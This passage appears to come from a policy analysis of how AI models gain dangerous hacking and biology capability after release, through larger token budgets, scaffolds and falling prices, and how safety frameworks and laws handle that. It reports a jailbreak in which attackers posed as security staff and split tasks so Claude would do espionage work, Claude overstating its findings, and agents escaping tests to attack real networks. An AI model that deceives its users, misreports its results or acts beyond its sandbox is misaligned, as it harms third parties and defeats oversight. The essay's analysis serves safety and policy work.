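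A threshold defined as completing the whole attack would be especially sensitive to the token budget. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish *The Last Ones*, with a limit of 100 million tokens. As of July, no model had finished it with fewer than 30 million. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures for a model that can take over the simulated network. This is the closest thing to a measured crossing of a threshold, since only the budget changes while the weights and the task stay the same. However, AISI used the large budget in its first published test of the model, so no one had cleared the model based on a test with a smaller one.

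Finishing the range is also a weaker result than it sounds, because *The Last Ones* gives the attacker a foothold in the network at the start, has no defenders, and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms.

AISI has since built a harder range called *Zero Energy*, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking.

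In this case the dangerous ability came from new models rather than new ways of running an old one. GPT-6 Astra would be an example of a released model crossing the threshold only if OpenAI had rated it below the threshold at launch and a larger budget or better scaffold had then raised it above. AISI compared different models, so its comparison offers no evidence of that.

### Cases after release

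Goemans and colleagues cite the best-documented attack with a released model as a gain from scaffolding. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, built an attack system around Claude Code. The system split its operations into small jobs, gave them to many instances of Claude and tracked progress over several days. The group targeted about thirty organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

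The scaffold mattered, since a chat window could not have run such an operation. But the case doesn't show that the scaffold gave Claude abilities that earlier tests had missed. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available security tools, and Anthropic describes the group's development work as focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". The group also jailbroke Claude by posing as staff of security firms doing defensive tests and by giving it small jobs that each looked harmless alone. Dividing the work this way both organised the attack and hid its purpose.

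Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic does not say that the campaign crossed one of its formal thresholds. The campaign seems to have made much wider use of abilities the model already had, but that might count as crossing a threshold defined by scale, such as automating most of an operation.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists two later incidents. In July 2026, an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's live network. In August, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous systems against several government organisations in an Asian country. The July incident began in a test, not with someone giving a released model more resources, and the account of the August attacks includes no earlier test for comparison. Booz Allen, a defence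 contractor that sells cyber services, argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk because the danger comes from the model, scaffold, tools and autonomy together. This is plausible, but these incidents cannot show how much each part contributed.

Some of the people who gain access to a released model have little skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code can write and run scripts that an attacker would once have had to handle personally. It also reports that one model used the progress a different model had already made in a target system, which saved time and money. A model can therefore do better after release, with the same weights, budget and scaffold, because its target has become weaker.

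Outside hacking, some released models have clearly gained a lot of capability without new training. Goemans and colleagues cite recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines its own candidate answers into better ones. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. This shows that the mechanism works, but the comparison did not test any dangerous abilities.

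None of these cases meets the definition of a crossing. That is limited reassurance, because attackers do not publish success rates. Someone could detect a crossing only by repeating the original threshold test on the released model with the new budget or scaffold.

### What holds the gains back

The main objection to worrying about such crossings is that the underlying model still limits capability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the most impressive scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol on *Zero Energy* also fit this view. Goemans and colleagues reply that gains after release increase the number of people who can do harm, even if the most that anyone can do still depends on the best model. This is a good argument for worrying about wider access, but in making it they concede that the largest jumps in ability will probably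 come from new models.

Performance also plateaus early in some domains, as it did on HealthBench's medical questions. AISI and Irregular warn that their results may not extend beyond hacking.

In biology, an attack also needs physical work. More tokens may improve a written plan, but someone still has to grow the culture and notice if it goes bad. Some laboratory skills are tacit, meaning that experts learn them by practice and struggle to put them into words, so a model's training data may contain little about them. Feedback is also slower. An agent can find out within seconds whether its code runs, but an experiment may take days and someone has to carry it out. If extra compute helps mainly where an agent can check its work, a model without a laboratory should gain much less from it in biology than in hacking.

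A person with a laboratory could report results back to the model, which could then use more tokens to interpret them. Goemans and colleagues also expect robots to give models new physical abilities, which they call embodiment gain. Both routes require equipment or a skilled person, and governments can control some of the materials. For example, United States policy directs federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. These physical requirements make it less likely that more tokens alone would carry a model past a danger threshold in biology, but they offer no protection against hacking, which is done entirely on computers.

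Even if each extra 18 points takes ten times as many tokens, the starting price for hacking is so low that several tenfold increases remain affordable. At the prices AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens cost about $85, so a billion would cost $850 and ten billion $8,500. A state-sponsored group could easily pay that for a valuable target. AISI also reports that a model used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step attack on a cloud system, through which an ordinary user could have reached other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

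Cost keeps out people with little money and limits how many targets anyone can attack. McFadyen and colleagues therefore suggest reading the high-budget end of a capability curve as what well-resourced groups could do, and the low-budget end as what almost anyone could do.

Providers can also limit use. When Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign, it banned the accounts it identified and notified the affected organisations. Sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers, and long runs should generally give a provider more to notice. But some break-ins had already succeeded by the time Anthropic detected the campaign.

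A limit on tokens would be harder to enforce. A provider receives separate requests, which software on the customer's machine can join into one long run, possibly across several accounts. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for unusual surges in inference, but they doubt that dangerous uses would stand out. Ordinary programming agents already use millions of tokens per task, so a 50-million-token attack may look like an afternoon of heavy programming use.

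### Models that nobody can recall

A developer cannot enforce monitoring or token limits on an open-weight model, because anyone can copy it and run it on a private machine. If someone later finds a scaffold that makes the model dangerous, the developer cannot withdraw the model, and people can easily share instructions for building the scaffold.

For now, open models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open models of mid-2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four and five months earlier. On *The Last Ones*, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months.

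They are also cheaper to run. AISI compared the price of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range:

| Model | Cost of 100 million tokens | Progress on *The Last Ones* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | Further than GLM-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | About as far as Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $1.19 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

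Someone could run DeepSeek's model about seventy times for the price of one Opus run. The repeats would help only if each run had some chance of getting past the step where the model usually fails, and DeepSeek's model made the least progress of any model in the table.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan coherently. A scaffold with better memory and planning might fix a planning problem after release, but a missing skill would be hard to add from outside the model. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so their scores are probably a little low.

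Falling prices can carry a model across a threshold even if no one improves its scaffold. Suppose a group can afford 10 million tokens per attempt, which gives the model in AISI's illustration a 17.5% success rate. If the price of running that model halves every year, the group can afford 14 million tokens after about six months, which raises the success rate to 20%. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall tenfold a year, which would make this much quicker. But their estimate is for the price of a given level of performance, which also falls when people switch to newer models, so the price of running one fixed model should fall more slowly.

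How long it takes to carry a released model past a danger threshold matters because developers keep releasing new open models. If an old model needs six months of improvements to cross the threshold, but a newer open model that is already past it comes out after four, the old model's gain adds little to the danger. Post-release gains matter most when they come quickly, as they do when someone raises the token limit.

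### Rare behaviour in billions of runs

A released model also handles far more queries than it did in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day. If a tester sends 1,000 queries and sees no dangerous answer, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence). At a billion similar queries a day, that would allow up to three million dangerous answers.

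Volume does not raise the success rate of a single run, so it isn't a crossing in the sense defined above. It raises the chance that at least one run somewhere does something dangerous. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that query *i* produces the behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. The probability of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

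If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries will reveal it about 0.1% of the time, but ten million queries will almost certainly produce it.

In practice, a few queries are much riskier than the rest. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each test query's elicitation probability, even when the model's actual answer was harmless, and study how the highest values grow with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* exceeds. They found that it approximately follows

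−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test queries. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 1 in 100 million and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will work once in 100 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 once in about 10. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no dangerous answer at all.

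Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using two Claude models and the versions of them from before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

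An error of a factor of ten is large for a safety decision, but a forecast that far off is still much better than assuming that zero observed failures means zero risk. The method depends on risk rising smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. If one query in 100,000 contained a trick that always worked and every other query had no chance of working, the test queries would not reveal it. The forecasts also assume that users ask the same kinds of questions as testers and that attackers don't learn from their failures.

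Running a model many times can reveal rare abilities as well as rare lapses. AISI usually runs a model about ten times on a cyber range. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, so people who run the same attack hundreds of times may succeed even if every test run failed. Agents can also, on rare occasions, do things that nobody asked for. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of AISI's hacking tests, agents used their internet access to act against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time.

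## How safety frameworks and laws allow for gains made after testing

A developer that expects a model to become more capable after release can strengthen its safeguards before the model reaches a capability threshold. The safety margin is the gap between the capability level at which the developer acts and the threshold. To choose a margin, the developer has to guess how much more capability other people will get from the same weights.

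### How large a margin has to be

Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards at a success rate of θ. With a margin of *m*, it acts as soon as its test gives

*S*(*b*₀, *a*₀) ≥ θ − *m*

The margin *m* is large enough if it at least equals the largest gain anyone will get from bigger budgets and better scaffolds before the next test.

In AISI's hacking illustration, the success rate rises by about 18 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a developer must apply safeguards once a model's success rate reaches 20%. If it tests with 2 million tokens and wants to cover runs of 50 million, it needs a margin of 25 points. That exceeds the threshold, so even a model that failed every task would need the safeguards. If it tests with 50 million tokens and wants to cover runs of 100 million, it needs a margin of about 5 points and would apply the safeguards at about 15%. Larger test budgets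 allow smaller margins because the developer measures gains that it would otherwise have to guess.

A margin can also cover doubt about the test itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced, without waiting for proof, that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. This caution allows for errors in measuring the current model, so a margin for later gains has to be added to it.

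### Anthropic's fixed buffer and what replaced it

Anthropic began with a numerical margin and dropped it after a year, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first version of the policy, from September 2023, used a buffer of six times the effective compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency improvements, so three times the compute with three times the efficiency counts as nine times as much. Anthropic also planned to retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, and to use 1% of compute for elicitation.

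If effective compute grew fourfold between tests, a sixfold buffer left a factor of only 1.5 for other improvements. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. One good new scaffold could therefore have used up the rest of the buffer, unless the last test had already included something similar.

In an October 2024 review that is still on its website, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its tests in that first year had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling or having the model write out its reasoning. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic had no technique that could predict it with confidence. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

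The new version dropped the buffer and the 1% rule. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the other interval from three to six months of accumulated enhancements, because Anthropic had found that the shorter schedule led to rushed elicitation. Testers now had to match the effort they expected from adversaries and estimate informally how further research would change the results. By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release without stronger safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The change accurately reflected what Anthropic could predict, but outsiders no longer had a number to check.

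Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December. The company now publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

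The policy sets no token budget for tests, and its rules for separate analyses do not mention a better scaffold or a lower price for an existing model. Those gains would be covered only in the next regular report. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a gain discovered just after that date could go unreported for about seven months.

One of Anthropic's two tests for automated AI research takes inference cost into account. A model meets this test if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A model that could do their work only at fifty times the cost would not meet the test, but it would if its running costs later fell tenfold, even with no change to its weights.

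### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests models with their highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same. It treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", watches for new techniques, and reassesses its evaluations "as needed".

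Even at max effort, a model stops after 2 million tokens if its scaffold sets that limit, so using the highest setting does not guarantee a large budget. The framework does not specify a number of tokens.

OpenAI also reassesses a released model when it significantly changes how it offers that model, for example by allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features. OpenAI makes these changes itself, but if a customer built a much better scaffold, OpenAI would have to notice it and decide that it mattered.

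In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, as a companion to the *Preparedness Framework*, which it described as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new document, the company applies "appropriate safety margins", without giving their size, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Such a condition could trigger retesting if it were concrete enough. For example, the company could retest when an outside agent beats its test score by ten points, but "better scaffolds appear" would be too vague to use.

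Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from 2025. Goemans and colleagues, many of whom work at the company, say the framework focuses on risks before release, as do Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They argue that developers should also keep testing models after release, whenever new ways of enhancing them appear.

### Why training-compute thresholds miss these gains

Some laws use training compute to identify the models that need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. These thresholds exempt developers of small models from the extra duties, and a developer can check before release whether a model exceeds them. But a model's training compute stays the same however people run it, so the thresholds don't account for capability gained from more reasoning compute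 or a better scaffold.

Adding inference compute to the training total would hardly help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train and uses 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, according to data compiled by Ruiloba Portilla. At the usual two operations per weight, a run of 100 million tokens takes about 10^18 operations, or one five-millionth of the training compute. A run long enough to change what a model achieves can therefore use far too little compute to affect a compute threshold.

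*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes two problems. In "threshold decoupling", a model below the compute threshold performs like one above it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. In "evaluation staleness", a developer tests a model at one inference budget and people later run it at a higher one.

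R1 is good evidence of decoupling, but DeepSeek had trained it to reason at length before release, so an ordinary test of the finished model would have shown what it could do. The AISI results on larger token budgets are much better evidence that a test can go out of date.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. This trades four orders of magnitude of inference compute for three of training compute, a ratio well within the range of published estimates. It is doubtful whether the trade would continue that far. Ord acknowledges that current methods often hit plateaus that no amount of compute can overcome, and that getting past them takes substantial research.

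Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus among models from every half-year studied, and thinks they somewhat weaken Ord's worry. On most of the benchmarks, though, newer models could use more tokens before their performance levelled off. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful but should allow for inference gains.

That allowance could be large. At the exchange rate of 1.16 calculated from Ruiloba Portilla's data, 100 times the inference compute replaces about 50 times the training compute. To allow for that gain, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 to about 2 × 10^23 operations, which would cover many models that pose little danger. The MIRI team's proposed international agreement would start oversight at 10^22 operations and ban training runs above 10^24, but its purpose is to halt the development of superintelligence.

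Ord suggests a second, lower threshold that would apply only to models trained to use a lot of inference compute. This would catch fewer harmless models but would make the rule more complicated. Regulators could also rely on tests of dangerous capabilities run with large inference budgets. According to Ord, the EU's AI Act already lets its AI Office designate models by capability, but SB 53 does not.

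### Whether the compute goes into deployment or training

Ord's broader argument is that the effects of inference compute depend on when developers use it.

If a developer uses 100 times the reasoning compute for each customer's task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a powerful new model has less immediate effect on the world. The first AI systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people, which would give policymakers and safety researchers time to study the systems before they spread.

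High running costs also make stolen or open weights less useful to anyone who wants to run a model at scale, because they still have to pay for inference. But someone who needs only a few difficult answers, such as information for making a chemical or biological weapon, can afford a lot of compute for each one, and with that much compute more models are capable enough to help. Capability thresholds exist largely to guard against such people, so the overall fall in the value of stolen weights provides limited reassurance.

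Deployed models can run in many smaller data centres, whereas training benefits from having all its chips in one place. Governments would therefore find it harder to track powerful AI by watching the largest sites, and export controls on chips would probably work less well.

Developers can instead use the extra compute during training. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers without the reasoning, and repeat the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, with a search through possible moves in place of written reasoning. Its final network played at a professional level even with the search turned off. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no laboratory do this successfully with language models.

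Gains of this kind end up in new weights, and the compute counts towards the EU's threshold, so they are not post-release gains. But outsiders could be unaware of them. Ord points out that the EU's threshold leads to oversight only once a developer puts a model on the market, so a company could build much stronger models for its own use without telling anyone. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models partly addresses this problem, but only at Anthropic.

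### What the law requires after release

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

In the EU, a Code of Practice details how developers of the most advanced models can meet the Act's requirements. According to Ord, developers have to account for inference compute when they assess a model. Goemans and colleagues add that developers have to monitor the model after it reaches the market. METR (2025) offers companies a template for a safety framework, and an older version of the template followed a draft of the Code. The template has sections on adequate resources for evaluation, estimated timelines to higher risk tiers, and monitoring after release. A capability curve would help with the timelines, since it shows how soon falling prices could bring a model to the next tier.

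The American state laws rely more on publication and incident reports. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 has required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that it will require annual independent audits from 2028.

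A regulator receives an incident report only after something has gone wrong, so the report will not reveal a rise in capability that nobody has misused yet. A published framework could reveal it earlier, but only if the company has committed to retesting. The regulator has little to enforce if that commitment uses a phrase such as "as needed." Annual audits could help if auditors ask when a company last tested its older models and with what budget.

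### Testing with larger budgets

Developers could publish a curve of capability against token budget for each dangerous skill, instead of a single score. The curve would show whether a model was still improving when the test stopped. It is also fairly cheap to produce, because testers can get the results for all smaller budgets from the longest runs. AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $7,800. The curve would still cover only the scaffold used in the test.

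Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can set for a call, and run their safety tests at that budget. This would catch companies that test a model at low effort but let customers run it at high effort. It would be much less effective for agents, which can use millions of tokens over hundreds of calls even when each call has a low limit. Developers also can't enforce a limit on open weights, so Caparelli Piochi suggests a disclosure in the model's documentation instead.

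AISI's minimum informative budgets would stop a developer from presenting a failure as evidence of safety when the model had only run out of tokens. Finding the minimum costs the most for long, difficult tasks, which are often the most important for safety.

Estimating the minimum token budget from a task's length would take less compute but be unreliable. If an hour-long hacking task takes a million tokens, AISI's fitted relation predicts that a 20-hour task takes 8 to 20 million. As of July 2026, no model had completed AISI's simulated 20-hour attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer who trusted the estimate would have stopped every run too early and concluded that no current model could complete the attack.

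### Forecasting from cheaper runs

Forecasting could replace some of the longest runs. Goemans and colleagues think it is especially promising for inference compute, because results tend to follow regular curves. The effects of scaffolds are harder to predict, and for private assets such as classified data, even the present effect is difficult to estimate. They say that developers cannot yet rely heavily on forecasts when making safety decisions.

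A forecast of the gains from a larger token budget can be too imprecise to show whether a model will cross a threshold. Suppose that 5 of 100 runs succeed within 2 million tokens and 17 succeed within 10 million, so a fivefold increase in the budget raises the success rate by 12 percentage points. If another fivefold increase adds the same amount, the success rate at 50 million tokens will be 29%. But with only 100 independent runs, this forecast has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The true rate could be 16%, below a 20% threshold, or 42%, more than twice the threshold.

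More runs would narrow that range, but short runs cannot show where the curve will level off or whether a new scaffold will raise it. Forecasts based on short runs are therefore a poor reason to skip a full test for a model near the threshold, though they take little compute and are useful for identifying models that need one.

### Matching the test to an attacker's resources

Goemans and colleagues argue that developers will find it increasingly hard to establish the most a model could ever do. They suggest asking what someone with given resources could get it to do within a given time. If that person can spend *M* dollars per attempt and a token costs *q* dollars, the test budget is

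*b*₀ = *M*/*q*

$1,000 buys about 1.2 billion tokens at the price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 85 cents per million tokens. Because prices fall, testers should calculate with the lowest price they expect before the next test, not the price on the day of testing.

This standard would account for the gains that a plausible attacker could afford, and it would stop developers from treating a small, convenient budget as sufficient. Its main drawback is the size of the tests needed for wealthy attackers. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons refers to a well-resourced team with millions of dollars, and one million dollars would buy more than a trillion tokens of Opus 4.6. Developers are unlikely to spend that much on repeated attempts at every task, so they would have to forecast the model's capability at the largest budgets.

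Attackers also differ in skill and equipment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a model. It reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. A test of written answers alone would have overstated what those novices could do. But trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers can't repeat them every time a model's price falls.

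CSIS also wants government agencies that buy frontier systems to require recurring evaluations and a new assessment after any material change in performance. That would cover improvements from scaffolds as well as from new weights, if someone notices the change. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new techniques. This would require few resources and would pick up published scaffolds, but would miss any that attackers keep private. To study the effect of classified data or specialised equipment, developers would need to work with the governments that hold them, and the results might not apply to data or equipment held by others.

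### Rules beyond the model

Goemans and colleagues conclude that better testing will not be enough, and propose rules for other parts of the AI industry. A company that builds an agent far more capable than the model inside it would share responsibility for testing that agent. Developers would need internal procedures for reviewing new uses of a model, such as offering it with extended reasoning. Agents could have unique identifiers and limits on what they may access. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities and look for signs of misuse. Governments could also strengthen society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help no matter what had made an attacker more capable.

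Each of these has drawbacks that Goemans and colleagues acknowledge. Regulators would have to find the few important agent builders among very many companies. Rules for organisations can turn into box-ticking or protect established companies from competition, and they do little about open-weight models. Cloud monitoring can conflict with customers' privacy and contracts.

These costs would be hard to justify if the base model set the limit on what scaffolds and inference compute can achieve. There is good evidence for that view, since Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Goemans and colleagues argue that rules for models should be "complemented rather than replaced", because cheaper gains let more people do harm.

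This reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. A known pathogen remains just as harmful when better AI models appear, so each older or open model that becomes able to help a novice make one adds to the risk. In hacking, defenders can use the newest models to find and repair flaws, so an attacker who gets last year's best performance from a cheap model may face harder targets. Controlling the newest models should therefore achieve more against hacking than against known biological weapons.

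Critics might also say the wider proposals are premature and would spread limited resources too thinly. Goemans and colleagues answer that governments will be unprepared if they wait until rules for models have clearly failed. This is a good reason to study cloud monitoring and rules for agent builders now, but a weaker reason to adopt them before anyone knows whether they work. Developers can already test with larger budgets and retest released models on a fixed schedule, without waiting for new institutions.
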